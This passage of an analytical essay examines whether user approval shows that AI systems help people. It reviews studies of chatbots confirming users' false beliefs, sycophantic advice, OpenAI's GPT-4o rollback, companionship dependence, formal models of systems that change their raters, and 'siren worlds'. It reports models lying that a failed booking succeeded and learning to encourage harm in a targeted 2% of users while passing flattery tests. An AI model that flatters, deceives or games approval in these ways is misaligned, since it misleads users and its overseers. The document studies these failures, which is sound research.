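At these rates, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 that carry a severe risk to users' beliefs. Risk also varies widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle carried a moderate or severe risk of some kind, compared with less than 1% of those about software.

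The rates of severe risk are less certain than they look. The grading model came within one level of human graders more than 95% of the time, but this is a loose test on a four-level scale. A model that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level of every human grade except "severe". Because severe cases are rare, small errors can also distort their rates. If the model wrongly graded 1 in 2,600 harmless conversations as severe, half of the severe cases for beliefs would be mistakes. Other errors led to undercounting, since the first filter missed slightly more than a tenth of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk. Sharma and colleagues warn against treating their figures as precise.

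### How users rated the risky conversations

The ratings come from a separate sample of more than 500,000 conversations that users rated between late 2024 and late 2025. Sharma and colleagues compared the share of thumbs-up ratings in each risky group with the share in the whole sample. They also looked for signs that a distortion had actually happened, such as a user saying she regretted sending a message Claude had written.

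| What was distorted | Thumbs-up when there was a moderate or severe risk | Thumbs-up when there were signs it had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Above average | Above average |
| Value judgements | Above average | Below average |
| Actions | Above average | Below average |

A thumbs-up was therefore slight evidence that a conversation was risky. Suppose 5% of rated conversations carry a risk, and users approve of 85% of those and 80% of all rated conversations. Then 5.3% of the approved conversations carry a risk, so a developer who chose approved conversations as examples of safe ones would do slightly worse than one who chose at random.

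Users may have been right to approve. Someone who asks for a script for a difficult phone call, uses it and is glad she did may have lost nothing, although her conversation could count as risky. Signs of actual distortion appeared in roughly 10% of the conversations with a moderate or severe risk to beliefs, and in about 2% of those with such a risk to actions. These shares are probably too low, because many effects would appear only after the conversation. Still, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge, some of the high ratings may reflect a settled wish to let someone else decide.

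Anthropic stresses that people usually asked for this help, with questions like "what should I do?" and "am I wrong?", and rarely pushed back on the answer. This is relevant to whether Claude had permission to help, but it doesn't show that the help was good for them.

The lower ratings in the last column show that people who regret something disapprove of it, but not how many of the people who were harmed come to regret it after living with the results. The signs of distorted values and actions often included expressions of regret, and a user who writes "I should have listened to my own intuition" will be less inclined to give a thumbs-up. Someone who sent a scripted message, lost a friend and never worked out why would probably not appear in that column at all. The entry for value judgements may also rest on very few cases, since Sharma and colleagues found no signs of distorted value judgements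 among the 1.5 million conversations.

Sharma and colleagues also tested a preference model, or reward model, that Anthropic had trained to prefer helpful, honest and harmless replies. They used 360 artificial prompts designed to invite disempowering replies, generated 32 replies to each, and had the model choose among them. The replies it chose were disempowering about as often as the others. The model therefore didn't filter out disempowering replies, but it didn't favour them either, though the raw ratings might suggest it would.

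### Why false beliefs kept their approval

Users who adopted false beliefs and appeared to act on them gave more thumbs-up than average. In one group of about 50 conversations, people came to believe, for example, that intelligence agencies were watching them, or that someone who had died was alive and stalking them. Some ended relationships, sent confrontational messages, lost money or became isolated. Most showed no regret and thanked Claude with phrases like "you've opened my eyes".

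Claude rarely invented these stories. More often, a user described a suspicion, Claude emphatically confirmed it, and the user built on the confirmation. In most groups of such conversations, the beliefs became more elaborate as the exchange went on. The user supplied much of the content, much like a user of Nozick's machine choosing experiences from a library.

Cases where Claude confirms a user's false belief are the closest real counterpart to the experience machine, because the belief protects the user's approval, just as it does for the woman in Nozick's machine who believes she has written a novel. A man who wrongly thinks his neighbours are spying on him approves of Claude for helping him see it, and he would have to doubt that belief in order to disapprove. Someone who sends a clumsy message to an ex-girlfriend may realise it was a mistake when she stops replying, but if this man's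 friends stop replying, he may decide that they are part of the plot.

In some ways his case is stronger evidence against trusting approval than Nozick's. A hedonist can say that the woman in the machine is right to approve. The man's approval is much harder to defend, because he is frightened and losing his friends, so his life is going badly even by a hedonist's standards. He also never had the choice that Nozick offers, since nobody asked him beforehand whether he wanted an assistant that would confirm his suspicions even if they were false. But he still lives among other people, so he might discover the truth and change his mind.

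The high ratings need the same caution as the low ones. Gratitude is one of the signs that a user has adopted a belief, so the classifier may detect satisfied believers more easily than doubtful ones. Anthropic also warns that people who rate conversations may not be typical and probably rate the very good and very bad ones most often. If a user closes the window in annoyance when Claude contradicts him, his disapproval isn't recorded. No one knows how the same users would have rated a more sceptical reply.

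### Advice that takes the user's side

Myra Cheng, a computer scientist at Stanford University, and her colleagues made that comparison by randomly assigning people to flattering or critical chatbots. Stanford's *AI overly affirms users asking for personal advice* (2026) summarises the version published in *Science*. The team first asked 11 AI models for personal advice. The requests included 2,000 prompts based on posts from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they have behaved badly, all from posters whom readers had agreed were in the wrong. Across the general advice and the Reddit cases, the models endorsed the user 49% more often than people did. They also endorsed 47% of a separate set of harmful actions, some of them deceitful or illegal. When one user said he had pretended to his girlfriend for two years that he was unemployed, a model replied that this seemed to come from a "genuine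 desire" to understand the relationship.

More than 2,400 participants then talked to an AI system about a conflict, either one from the forum or one of their own. People who got the flattering version trusted it more and were more likely to want to return to it. They were also more convinced that they were in the right and less willing to apologise or make amends. Yet participants rated the two versions as equally objective, so they apparently couldn't tell when an AI system was flattering them.

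The earlier preprint, *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025), reports the size of these effects in two experiments with 1,604 people. The table shows how much higher or lower the average score was with the flattering version.

| What participants rated | Read a reply about a conflict from the forum | Discussed their own conflict |
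|---|---|---|
| How far they were in the right | +62% | +25% |
| Willingness to repair the relationship | −28% | −10% |
| Quality of the AI system's response | +9% | +9% |
| Trust in its competence | +6% | +8% |
| Likelihood of using it again | +13% | +13% |

Flattery changed people's view of the conflict much more than it changed their rating of the AI system. A single user might hardly notice that she preferred the flattering version. But a company that tests two versions on thousands of users can easily detect a 9% difference in quality ratings and may release the flattering version because of it.

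These experiments compare flattery with criticism. In the live conversations, the researchers instructed one version of the AI to treat the user's behaviour as justified and the other to treat it as unjustified. Without a neutral version, we can't tell how much of the gap comes from flattery making people more stubborn and how much from criticism making them more apologetic. Some participants in the live experiment may have had nothing to apologise for, because it deliberately used ambiguous disputes, whereas in the forum cases other people had judged the poster to be at fault. The researchers measured only what people intended to do, so we don't know how many apologies the flattery prevented.

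Even so, the live experiment shows that a user's rating leaves out the views of other people the answer concerns. If the translator asks her assistant whether she has neglected her old friends and it tells her she hasn't, she can give the answer a thumbs-up, but her friends can't rate it.

### The GPT-4o update

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) shows how users' approval contributed to the company's decision to release an overly agreeable model. OpenAI rolled out the model, an update to GPT-4o, in ChatGPT on 24 and 25 April 2025. According to the company, it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. By 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong and changed the model's standing instructions. The next day, it began restoring the previous version.

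Users' approval influenced both the training of the update, through the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal described earlier, and the decision to release it. OpenAI gave the new version to a small number of users, who seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but the company had no specific test for sycophancy at that stage. It released the update on the strength of the users' approval despite the testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

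The user test was a poor check on the training because both relied on whether people liked the answers. If people rate agreeable answers highly, training on their ratings can make a model more agreeable, and a test of whether people like the model will then give good results. The expert testers were looking for something other than immediate appeal, so their vague unease may have been more informative than many more positive ratings from users.

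OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed, because the company had changed several things at once, including how the model used memory, and gave only an early assessment of their joint effect. It was also monitoring user feedback, among other signals, during the two days in which it recognised the problem. It noted that a thumbs-down usually means something has gone wrong, which fits the earlier point that disapproval can be more informative than approval.

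OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, blamed the sycophancy on too much attention to short-term feedback, and the company promised to give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That should help when users come to regret what a model encouraged them to do. It would help less with someone who believes his neighbours are spying on him, since he might stay satisfied for years. OpenAI later promised to block releases over concerns about a model's behaviour, even when user tests looked good.

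### Wanting an AI system more while liking it less

Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, tracked people's approval of AI over four weeks of conversations. They used a steering vector, a pattern of activity inside a model that researchers can add or subtract to change its behaviour. Adding the vector made the model friendlier and more personal, so that it joked, expressed feelings and claimed experiences of its own, while subtracting it made the model formal and distant.

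The researchers randomly assigned 2,028 British adults to one of five versions of an AI system, which ranged from distant to befriending. Participants talked to their version for five to ten minutes every weekday, either about personal and emotional matters or about British politics. Another 1,506 people had one conversation and answered questions a month later.

Kirk and colleagues distinguish liking something (the pleasure it gives) from wanting it (the urge to seek it out or continue). After the first conversation, people rated the befriending versions 11 points more engaging than the distant ones on a 100-point scale. By the twentieth, the gap had narrowed to 4 points. But over the month, people with a befriending version felt sadder when conversations ended and became keener to have AI companionship in future, by about 6 points on each measure.

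The befriending versions slightly improved people's mood after each conversation, but this effect faded over the weeks, and they had no detectable effect on emotional or social health. For emotional health, the plausible range ran from 0.05 standard deviations worse to 0.05 better, so even the largest plausible benefit was smaller than the average gain of 0.09 from leaving Facebook for a month. These results compare befriending versions with cold ones, so they don't show whether using either was better than using none.

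People's first impressions therefore overstated how engaging they would later find a befriending AI system. After four weeks, though, they still rated the befriending versions as more engaging, so a developer who waited that long to ask could still have chosen one that did nothing for users' health.

In two comparisons from Kirk and colleagues, ratings of how helpful the AI system was matched the health results better than ratings of how engaging it was. People rated the befriending versions no more helpful than the distant ones, at the start or later. Averaged over the month, people who discussed emotional topics also rated the system less helpful than those who discussed politics did, and they finished with slightly worse emotional health. These are only two comparisons, and a political conversation may be helpful in a way that has little to do with health. But they suggest that the translator's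 company would learn more by asking what her assistant has helped her with than by asking whether she enjoys talking to it.

Kirk and colleagues also found that 23% of individual participants came to want the AI system more while liking it less, a pattern they treat as a possible sign of dependency. That is less than the roughly 28% expected if the two changes were unrelated, given that 68% of participants showed rising wanting and 41% showed falling liking. The random assignment gives better evidence. For every 23 people who got a befriending version instead of a distant one, about one more showed the pattern. When people also discussed emotional topics instead of politics, about one more in every 11 showed it.

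The increase in sadness came mostly in the final week, when participants were about to lose daily access, so some of it may have been about the study ending. Being sad to say goodbye isn't necessarily bad, since people grow attached to friends even as the novelty wears off. Kirk and colleagues are more concerned because participants also felt less understood over the weeks, most of all with the befriending versions.

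People liked a moderately befriending version best and were put off by the most befriending one. But the moderate version also produced the most attachment and the most demand for future companionship. The researchers estimated that the typical model released in 2025 was already fairly close to it. A developer who picked the version people found most engaging would therefore tend to pick the one they were most reluctant to give up.

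### Longer and heavier use

OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology ran a trial of similar length with 981 people, reported in *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025). The researchers randomly assigned participants to use ChatGPT by text, with a neutral voice or with a more expressive voice for at least five minutes a day. After four weeks, participants were on average slightly less lonely but socialised slightly less with other people. The trial had no comparison group without a chatbot, so holidays or the time of year could explain both changes.

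People who used ChatGPT for longer each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it, and spent less time with other people, even after the researchers accounted for how lonely, dependent and sociable they had been earlier. But participants chose how much to use it beyond the required minimum. A woman whose flatmate moves out in the second week may talk to ChatGPT more because she is lonely, and the figures would look the same as if ChatGPT had made her lonely.

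Time spent is also a kind of approval, and in one respect it matched the outcomes. People spent the most time with the expressive voice, about 6.2 minutes a day compared with 4.4 for text, and at the same level of use they finished slightly less lonely and less dependent than text users. But the advantages of voice shrank among heavy users. The comparison also isn't fully randomised, because it adjusts for time spent, which partly depended on the version people had.

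Average ratings can also hide what happens to the most affected users. Phang, Lampe and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 3 million conversations for a companion report, *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT*, and found that a small number of users accounted for a disproportionate share of the strongest emotional cues. An update could make those users much more dependent while barely changing the overall approval rate.

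*Living with AI Companions* (2026) followed users of Character.AI, a service where people talk to AI characters, for about a year. It links sustained use for companionship to lower wellbeing, through less contact with other people. Of the 1,182 users in the first survey, 439 answered the second, and 331 of those were still using chatbots. People may keep using a companion because it helps, because they are attached to it, or because they have fewer people left to talk to, so the 331 are not necessarily satisfied customers, though a company could present them that way. Without random assignment, the study can't reliably separate these causes. Most of the original users also didn't return for the second survey, although the researchers tried to correct for that.

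### Cases where users approved and benefited

Some users who say that a chatbot makes them feel better are right. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026), a review of research on AI companions, describes experiments in which talking to a companion relieved loneliness more than watching YouTube, writing a journal or using a task-focused AI assistant did, and about as much as talking to a stranger. People felt better largely because they felt heard, even though the labelling experiments found that people feel less heard when they think a reply comes from an AI system.

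The review also describes a six-week study at a college, in which students assigned a companion app designed to support wellbeing improved in emotional and general wellbeing compared with students who had no app. This is consistent with the findings of Kirk and colleagues, who compared friendlier and colder versions of a general-purpose model, because an app built around wellbeing may help people in ways that friendliness alone doesn't. Some of the benefit could also have come from students knowing they had been given something meant to help.

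Users who approve of an AI system can be right about such a benefit even when an alternative would help them more. In another study in the review, students' loneliness fell less when they texted an AI companion every day than when they texted a randomly chosen person. The people texting each other had briefly met face to face first, which may have given them an advantage, and the chatbot may not have remembered earlier conversations. Similarly, the translator may be right that spending her evenings talking to the assistant is better than sitting alone, but her company would also need to know how this compares with seeing the two friends she has lost touch with.

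## Formal models of systems that can change the people who judge them

A chatbot that confirms a man's false belief that his neighbours are spying on him changes the person who will later rate it. Standard methods of training AI systems don't account for this, because they treat the preferences a system should satisfy as fixed. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) describe a model in which preferences can change, and use it to compare eight goals that a developer might give a system. All eight fail in some cases, by rewarding the system for changing people in ways they may not want or by leaving it able to do almost nothing.

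### A decision process with a changing judge

Engineers often use a Markov decision process to model a system that acts repeatedly. At each step the world is in some state, the system takes an action, and the action may change the state. A reward function scores each step, and the system's task is to get the highest total score. The reward function stays the same throughout.

Carroll and colleagues add the person's cognitive state, written θ (theta), to the model. It includes anything that affects how she scores the system's actions, such as her preferences, beliefs and emotions. One action can now change both the world and the person. When the translator's assistant declines an invitation on her behalf, she stays at home that evening, and she may also come to like evenings at home a little more.

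Their "dynamic reward" decision process has five parts:

- **S**, the possible states of the world
- **Θ**, the cognitive states the person could reach
- **A**, the actions open to the system
- **T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)**, the probability that the world moves to s′ and the person to θ′ if the system takes action a when they are in s and θ
- **R_θ(s, a, s′)**, the score that a person in cognitive state θ gives to that step

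The reward function depends on θ because two versions of the same person can score the same step differently. A version can also score steps that the person won't live through as that version. For example, the translator could have had a view about spending her evenings talking to an assistant before she had one.

A case is *normatively ambiguous* if no single policy (a rule for what the system does in each situation) is best according to every cognitive state the person could reach. Someone then has to decide which states' scores count. Nozick's experience machine is ambiguous for anyone who would refuse to enter it but would choose to stay once inside.

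In the model, the system knows all of a person's possible selves and exactly how its actions lead from one to another. Real systems have to estimate both, but the difficulties that follow arise even with perfect knowledge.

### Bob and the conspiracy theories

In the main example, a system can show Bob conspiracy theories or leave him alone. If it shows them to him, he is a conspiracy theorist at the next step. If it leaves him alone, he is his natural self. The two Bobs score the system's actions like this:

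| | Leaving Bob alone | Showing him conspiracy theories |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Bob | +10 | −100 |
| Influenced Bob | −100 | +100 |

Natural Bob never wants to see the theories, even if he comes to believe them, while Influenced Bob always wants to see them, even if he stops believing them. No policy is best for both, so the case is normatively ambiguous.

Suppose the developer tells the system to maximise Bob's approval as he feels it at each step. Carroll and colleagues call this real-time reward:

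**real-time reward = the sum, over every step t, of R_θt(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)**

Here θt is Bob's cognitive state at step t. If the system leaves him alone for H steps, it collects 10H. If it shows him the theories from the start, natural Bob scores the first step at −100 and influenced Bob scores each later step at +100, for a total of 100H − 200.

| Number of steps (H) | Always leave him alone | Always show him the theories |
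|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | −100 |
| 2 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 30 | 100 |
| 10 | 100 | 800 |

Over three or more steps, the system gets a higher total score by turning Bob into a conspiracy theorist, because it loses 110 points once and gains 90 at every later step. If natural Bob objected a hundred times as strongly and gave the opening step −10,000, influencing him would still produce a higher total over 113 or more steps. Carroll and colleagues prove a more general version for cases with two possible selves and an irreversible change. If the average score per step after the change is higher than the best average without it, a system that plans far enough ahead will bring the change about.

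The scores in the model are the person's judgements about what the system should do. A hedonist who read them instead as units of pleasure might accept this result, just as she might recommend Nozick's machine. In another of the paper's examples, the original self and the changed self would both rather be left alone. The original self gives 5 points for being left alone and 0 for being influenced, while the changed self gives 25 and 20. Over three steps, leaving the person alone earns 15 points, but influencing her twice and then stopping earns 0 + 20 + 25 = 45. The system influences her although neither self wants it to, because the influence makes her score both options higher. The translator's ratings would rise in the same way if an assistant lowered her standard for a good evening.

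Adding up the scores of different selves also assumes that they use the same scale. Natural Bob could protect himself by reporting a much stronger objection, but influenced Bob could then report much greater enthusiasm. The model has no rule for where this escalation should end.

The paper compares Bob with Diana, who is tired and scrolling on her phone. An AI personal trainer can nudge her to work out or do nothing. Tired Diana doesn't want nudges, but once she has energy she wants them always. Her scores are the same as Bob's, with nudges in place of conspiracy theories. Many people would want the system to nudge Diana and leave Bob alone, though some would call the nudge paternalistic. But any goal that depends only on the scores must treat the two cases the same way.

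### Whose judgement should count

A third example comes from the philosopher Derek Parfit. A man named Derek wants above all to be a poet but does nothing about it. His assistant could motivate him, but he dislikes living as a poet once he does. The table shows what a system would do for Derek, and for Bob when he starts as his natural self with at least three steps ahead.

| Objective | Whose judgement counts | Bob | Derek |
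|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | The present self at each step, added up | Influences him | Leaves him alone |
| Myopic reward | The present self, looking one step ahead | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Final reward | The self at the end | Influences him | Pushes him into poetry until the last step |
| Initial reward | The self at the start | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
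| Natural shifts reward | The selves he would have had without the system | Leaves him alone | Pushes him into poetry |
| Constrained real-time reward | The present self, but the system may not alter how he develops | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |
| Privileged reward | One self that the developer selects | Depends on the selection | Depends on the selection |
| ParetoUD | Every possible self | Leaves him alone | Leaves him alone |

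Five of the eight objectives leave Bob alone, which looks like success until one remembers that they also leave Diana on the couch.

In Bob's case, real-time reward goes wrong only when the system plans ahead, so a developer might limit it to one step. But some kinds of influence increase reward immediately. A misleading headline gets a click now and makes the reader distrust the site later, so a system that looks one step ahead will use it, while one that looks further ahead may not. Shortening the horizon can therefore remove one bad incentive and introduce another. It can also be hard to tell how far ahead a system looks. In 2016, YouTube selected each video by predicting how long the viewer's whole session would last. The system chose one video at a time, but the length of a session also depends on what it recommends next. Carroll and colleagues argue that if a company keeps retraining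 such a system on the results of its own recommendations, and its predictions are accurate enough, it ends up choosing as a long-term planner would.

**The initial self.** A developer could ask people what they want before the system has affected them, then hold the system to those answers. This protects Bob, but only if the developer asks him early enough. If he was already a conspiracy theorist, the system would keep him one and pull him back if he began to doubt. Asking him again every year wouldn't help, because each year he would ask for more of the same. A therapy chatbot that learned its goals from a client with unhealthy habits of thought would encourage those habits, even if the client was about to question them. A system that serves only a person's starting preferences can still change the person. Derek's initial self, for example, values poetry so highly that the system pushes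 him into a life that he hates once he becomes a poet.

People change without help from AI, so developers could evaluate a system by the preferences a person would have developed if it had never existed. This avoids holding the person to her initial preferences, but it gives up on helping her become wiser than she would have been anyway. It also fails Derek, who would have kept dreaming of poetry without the assistant. The constrained version forbids the system to alter a person's development at all, a rule under which a tutor or therapist could hardly do the job.

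**A privileged self.** A developer who knows which version of a person has the right values can use that version's scores. Coherent extrapolated volition, Yudkowsky's proposal to follow what people would want if they knew more, takes this approach. The model doesn't specify how to find the right version, and a system that serves that version may still lead the actual person away from it. This happens in Derek's case if the developer privileges his ambition.

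### The verdict of the final self

Final reward is certification by endorsement in mathematical form. The person lives through everything, and whoever she has become at the end scores the whole of it:

**final reward = the sum, over every step t, of R_θH(s_t, a_t, s_t+1)**

θH is her cognitive state after the last step. The appeal of this objective is that people usually understand a choice better once they have lived with it. It also resembles the usual way of training chatbots on human ratings, in which a rater reads a whole answer and then judges it in whatever frame of mind the answer has left her. Carroll and colleagues suggest that this could help to explain why chatbots flatter and deceive.

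Real-time reward needed three steps to make Bob's conversion worthwhile, because natural Bob scored the opening step. Under final reward, one step is enough. If the system shows him the theories, the Bob who gives the verdict scores that step at +100. If it leaves him alone, the Bob who gives the verdict scores it at +10. His original objection never enters the total. The difference of 90 points has two parts:

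**100 − 10 = [−100 − 10] + [100 − (−100)] = −110 + 200**

The bracket worth −110 is natural Bob's comparison of the two actions, and the bracket worth 200 is how much more influenced Bob likes the same theories than natural Bob did. On this accounting, the whole gain comes from changing Bob's standard. But the total can also be split using influenced Bob's standard, by which the theories are 200 points better than being left alone. The total is 110 points lower than that because, in influenced Bob's view, natural Bob rated being left alone too highly. Both calculations are correct, so someone has to choose which Bob's standard to use before anyone can say how much of a rise in approval reflects a better outcome.

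An evaluator who collects only a yes or a no will get a yes from final Bob whichever life he got. His approval is equally likely either way (a likelihood ratio of 1), so it can't help her decide which life is better. Waiting longer doesn't help either, because the gap in favour of conversion grows from 90 points after one step to 900 after ten. For the same reason, hindsight ratings can correct people's mistaken predictions but not a change in their standards.

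Derek's case reveals another weakness of final reward, since a system that aims at a final verdict can gain by arranging when the person gives it. The best plan is to push Derek into poetry until the last step and then stop. The verdict then comes from the ambitious Derek, who thinks well of years spent writing, rather than from the poet who disliked them. The translator's company could do something similar without AI by sending its survey just after her holiday.

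This can happen without a sinister outcome or an insincere answer. Carroll and colleagues imagine Alice, who asks her AI assistant to help her eat better and to refuse any later request for unhealthy food. If its developers trained it to maximise her later satisfaction, it may have learned that soothing her worries about health works better than constantly encouraging good habits. Alice ends up eating badly, feeling no guilt and being truly satisfied, though she might have been horrified by this when she made the request.

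Philosophers have had the same argument about nudges, such as putting fruit at the front of a canteen. L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein (2019) proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges afterwards that it made her better off. Richard Pettigrew (2022) replied that this test can mislead if the nudge manipulated her into new preferences, and suggested requiring her agreement both before and after. Under that requirement, natural Bob would protect himself by refusing, but so would tired Diana.

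Final approval is much more reliable when all the system's options would leave the person with the same standards. If the assistant offers the translator two ways of sending invoices, a year of using either is unlikely to change what she wants from an invoice, so her later preference is good evidence. If it offers her two sets of friends, a year with either might well change what she wants from a friend, so her later preference is weaker evidence.

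### A veto for every possible self

The eighth objective, ParetoUD, is Carroll and colleagues' own proposal. It extends Pettigrew's test to every self the person could become. A policy π is *unambiguously desirable* if

**EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(inaction) for every θ in Θ**

EU_θ is the total score that a person in cognitive state θ expects to give. In any possible state, she can veto a policy she thinks is worse than having no system. From the remaining policies, the system picks one that it can't improve for her in one state without making it worse for her in another.

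The rule sometimes allows the system to help. Suppose Taylor can't decide whether to become a cook or a teacher. The cook Taylor might become would recommend cooking, and the teacher would recommend teaching, but both agree with the present Taylor that staying undecided is worst, so the system may encourage either career. Each self compares only its own scores, so nobody has to measure the cook's enthusiasm against the teacher's.

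With Bob, the rule permits only inaction, because natural Bob vetoes the conspiracy theories. But suppose Bob's feed already shows the theories unless someone intervenes, and the proposal is to stop showing them. Influenced Bob gives −100 to a feed without them and +100 to a feed with them, so he vetoes the change. The rule now permits only continuing to show the theories, although the scores are the same as before and only the action that counts as doing nothing has changed.

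The reversal question arises again here, because a rule that requires unanimity can reject both a change and its opposite without the explanation that Bostrom and Ord ask for. Its defenders can say that the rule is meant only to guarantee that the system's existence harms nobody by their own standards, not to find the best life. That guarantee is worth having if life without the system is a sensible point of comparison, but it is often unclear what that life would be. Researchers studying how social media feeds amplify posts have compared those feeds with chronological feeds, random recommendations, other recommendation systems and no platform at all. In the clickbait example, Carroll and colleagues treat serving ordinary news as inaction, and say that this choice is somewhat arbitrary.

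For the translator, "inaction" could mean never having had an assistant, or switching it off today. The company would presumably find the second easier to test, but the more the assistant has harmed her, the more that comparison favours it. If her skills have declined and she has lost touch with her old friends, every version of her may dread life without it, and the assistant would then pass.

Vetoes also multiply as systems become more powerful, so the rule most restricts the systems that can change people most. If a system could turn Taylor into someone who hated both jobs and preferred indecision, this possible self would veto all career advice, even if the system never intended to create it. The restriction may be sensible caution, but it would allow such systems to do little.

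### Endorsement as one constraint among several

Kanwal and Tran (2026), in *Constructive Alignment*, make a similar complaint. Since inaction always passes the unanimity test, they expect the rule to recommend doing nothing in many real situations. They also think it is unrealistic to try to stop AI systems from influencing what people want. They would have a system pursue its best estimate of a person's wellbeing, including both satisfied preferences and more objective aspects of flourishing, within five constraints:

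- **Inner coherence.** The system should not stir up too much conflict between a person's momentary wants, goals, commitments and values.
- **Reflective endorsement.** The person she is at the end should not strongly wish that things had gone differently in some way that was readily available.
- **Bounded influence.** Her preferences should not move too far or too fast from where they would have gone under some baseline.
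- **Epistemic integrity.** Factual errors in the beliefs that shape her preferences should not be expected to grow.
- **Empowerment under uncertainty.** The less sure the system is of what she wants, the more it should keep her options open.

Despite its name, the endorsement constraint doesn't require the person to be well informed or to think carefully. It asks only for retrospective endorsement, judged by the person's final preferences, so converted Bob passes. Unlike under final reward, though, the system gains nothing from extra approval and only has to avoid serious regret. This is the strongest use of endorsement, because regret tends to be better evidence than gladness. It remains unclear whether the other constraints catch cases where people ought to have regrets but don't.

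Epistemic integrity is the most important constraint here. If the conspiracy theories are false, showing them to Bob increases his errors and the constraint forbids it, however much he comes to like them. The same goes for the man who thought his neighbours were spying on him. Nudging Diana off the couch needn't mislead her about anything. Kanwal and Tran can therefore distinguish two cases with identical scores, because their model represents beliefs separately from preferences. The constraint would also forbid Nozick's machine, whose users come to believe that they have written novels. A hedonist would object that this begs the question, since she thinks a blissful false belief doesn't harm the person who holds it.

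Even so, the constraint only requires that errors not grow. An assistant could satisfy it for years without ever correcting the businessman's false beliefs about the family that deceives him. The translator may have no false belief about how her assistant chose her friends, because she may never have thought about it. Sumner's condition is more demanding, since it requires that no further information would change her assessment.

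Bounded influence needs a baseline, so it has the same difficulty about inaction, though Kanwal and Tran allow the baseline to vary. For a tutoring system, it might be a human tutor. Their formula compares the *average* preferences that two policies would produce. If a system pushed a person hard to the political left or hard to the right on the toss of a coin, her average position on a simple left–right scale would not move, and the constraint would detect no influence. Measuring the distance for each possible outcome and then averaging would detect it.

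Inner coherence gives little protection against a thorough conversion, since a man whose wants, commitments and values all revolve around a conspiracy may have less inner conflict than most people. An empowerment constraint protects people while the system is unsure what they want. If the system has made someone's wants simple and predictable, it will be more certain what that person wants, and the constraint will weaken when the person may need it most.

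Several checks can provide stronger evidence than one if their errors are independent. Suppose each check passes 90% of good outcomes and 30% of bad ones. Passing three such checks would raise an evaluator's confidence from 50% to 96%, just above the 95% standard for certification used earlier. But independence is hard to achieve, because a system can't observe preferences or beliefs and has to infer all of them from the same conversations. A user who hides her doubts from her assistant could distort every measurement.

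Kanwal and Tran sketch a method but do not test it. They leave open how to measure each quantity, how much to tolerate and which baseline to use, which they say are partly choices about values. They also concede that comparing people with how they would have developed on their own is a poor standard when that development includes addiction, discrimination or violence.

### Siren worlds

Approval can also fail when the judge doesn't change. In 2014 Stuart Armstrong, a researcher in AI safety, imagined a malicious AI system so tightly controlled that it could only design possible futures and show them to people, who would inspect them and decide which one to bring about. The system would design what Armstrong called a siren world, a future that looks irresistible on inspection but hides terrible suffering where the inspectors don't think to look. The suffering could stay hidden because a whole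 future is too complicated for anyone to check completely.

Armstrong then argued that the problem does not require a malicious designer. If siren worlds are possible, a wide enough search of possible futures would include them, so a search for the future that people would approve of most could select one even if nobody intended to deceive them. He also described a less sinister type, the marketing world, which hides no deliberate evil but is arranged to impress inspectors as much as possible. The best future is unlikely to be the one that looks best, because people in it would have more worthwhile things to do than look happy for inspectors.

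Suppose, for example, that there are a million possible futures, and inspectors score each from 0 to 100. Ten thousand are good and score between 75 and 95. Ten are sirens, which are terrible and score 99. The rest are poor and score below 60. If the inspectors approve every future that scores at least 75, they approve 10,010, of which 10,000 are good. An approved future picked at random is therefore 99.9% likely to be good, which is above the 95% standard.

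Now suppose that a system examines some of the futures, chosen at random, and selects the one with the highest score.

| Futures examined | Chance of finding a good one | Chance that the winner is a siren |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 63% | 0.1% |
| 1,000 | Over 99.9% | 1% |
| 10,000 | Almost 100% | 10% |
| 100,000 | Almost 100% | 65% |
| 1,000,000 | 100% | 100% |

The inspectors are equally reliable in every row. Their approval is excellent evidence about a future chosen at random, but worthless if a system searched every possible future for one they would approve. The likelihood ratio for approval therefore depends on how a system found the outcome as well as on who judges it. A developer who measured this ratio on ordinary outputs couldn't assume that it still held after years of training for approval.

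The effect is sometimes milder. If each score is instead the future's true quality plus an equally variable amount of superficial appeal, and both follow bell curves, about half of the highest-scoring future's lead over the average score will come from appeal. But its true quality still rises with a wider search, from about 1.1 standard deviations above average for the best of 10 to 2.3 for the best of 1,000. Whether a wider search does harm depends on how common extremely deceptive futures are compared with extremely good ones, which nobody knows.

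Armstrong's remedy was to search less. People could choose at random among acceptable futures, take the first acceptable one they find, or consider only the results of a few real decisions. Twenty-five yes-or-no decisions lead to about 33 million futures. He thought this was probably too few to include a marketing world, provided that none of the decisions switched on a system that itself optimised for approval. In the table, the best place to stop is around 1,000, but working that out requires already knowing how many sirens there are. Settling for a lower score also doesn't by itself improve the aspects of a future that the inspectors overlook.

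### Training on simulated users

Early experiments with small language models found both targeting of particular people and selection for appearances. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained such models to win thumbs-up ratings from users simulated by other AI models. In one setting, where a booking tool failed and the user couldn't see the error, the model learned to claim that the booking had gone through. When the researchers added a second model to remove harmful conversations from the training data, the first model stopped lying but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

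The researchers simulated therapy conversations in which only 2% of users would reward the model for encouraging harmful behaviour. The model learned to recognise these users from their descriptions and encouraged their harmful behaviour, while giving everyone else sensible advice. Winning over all of these users could raise overall approval by at most two percentage points. The trained model also scored no differently from the original on standard tests for flattery and toxicity.

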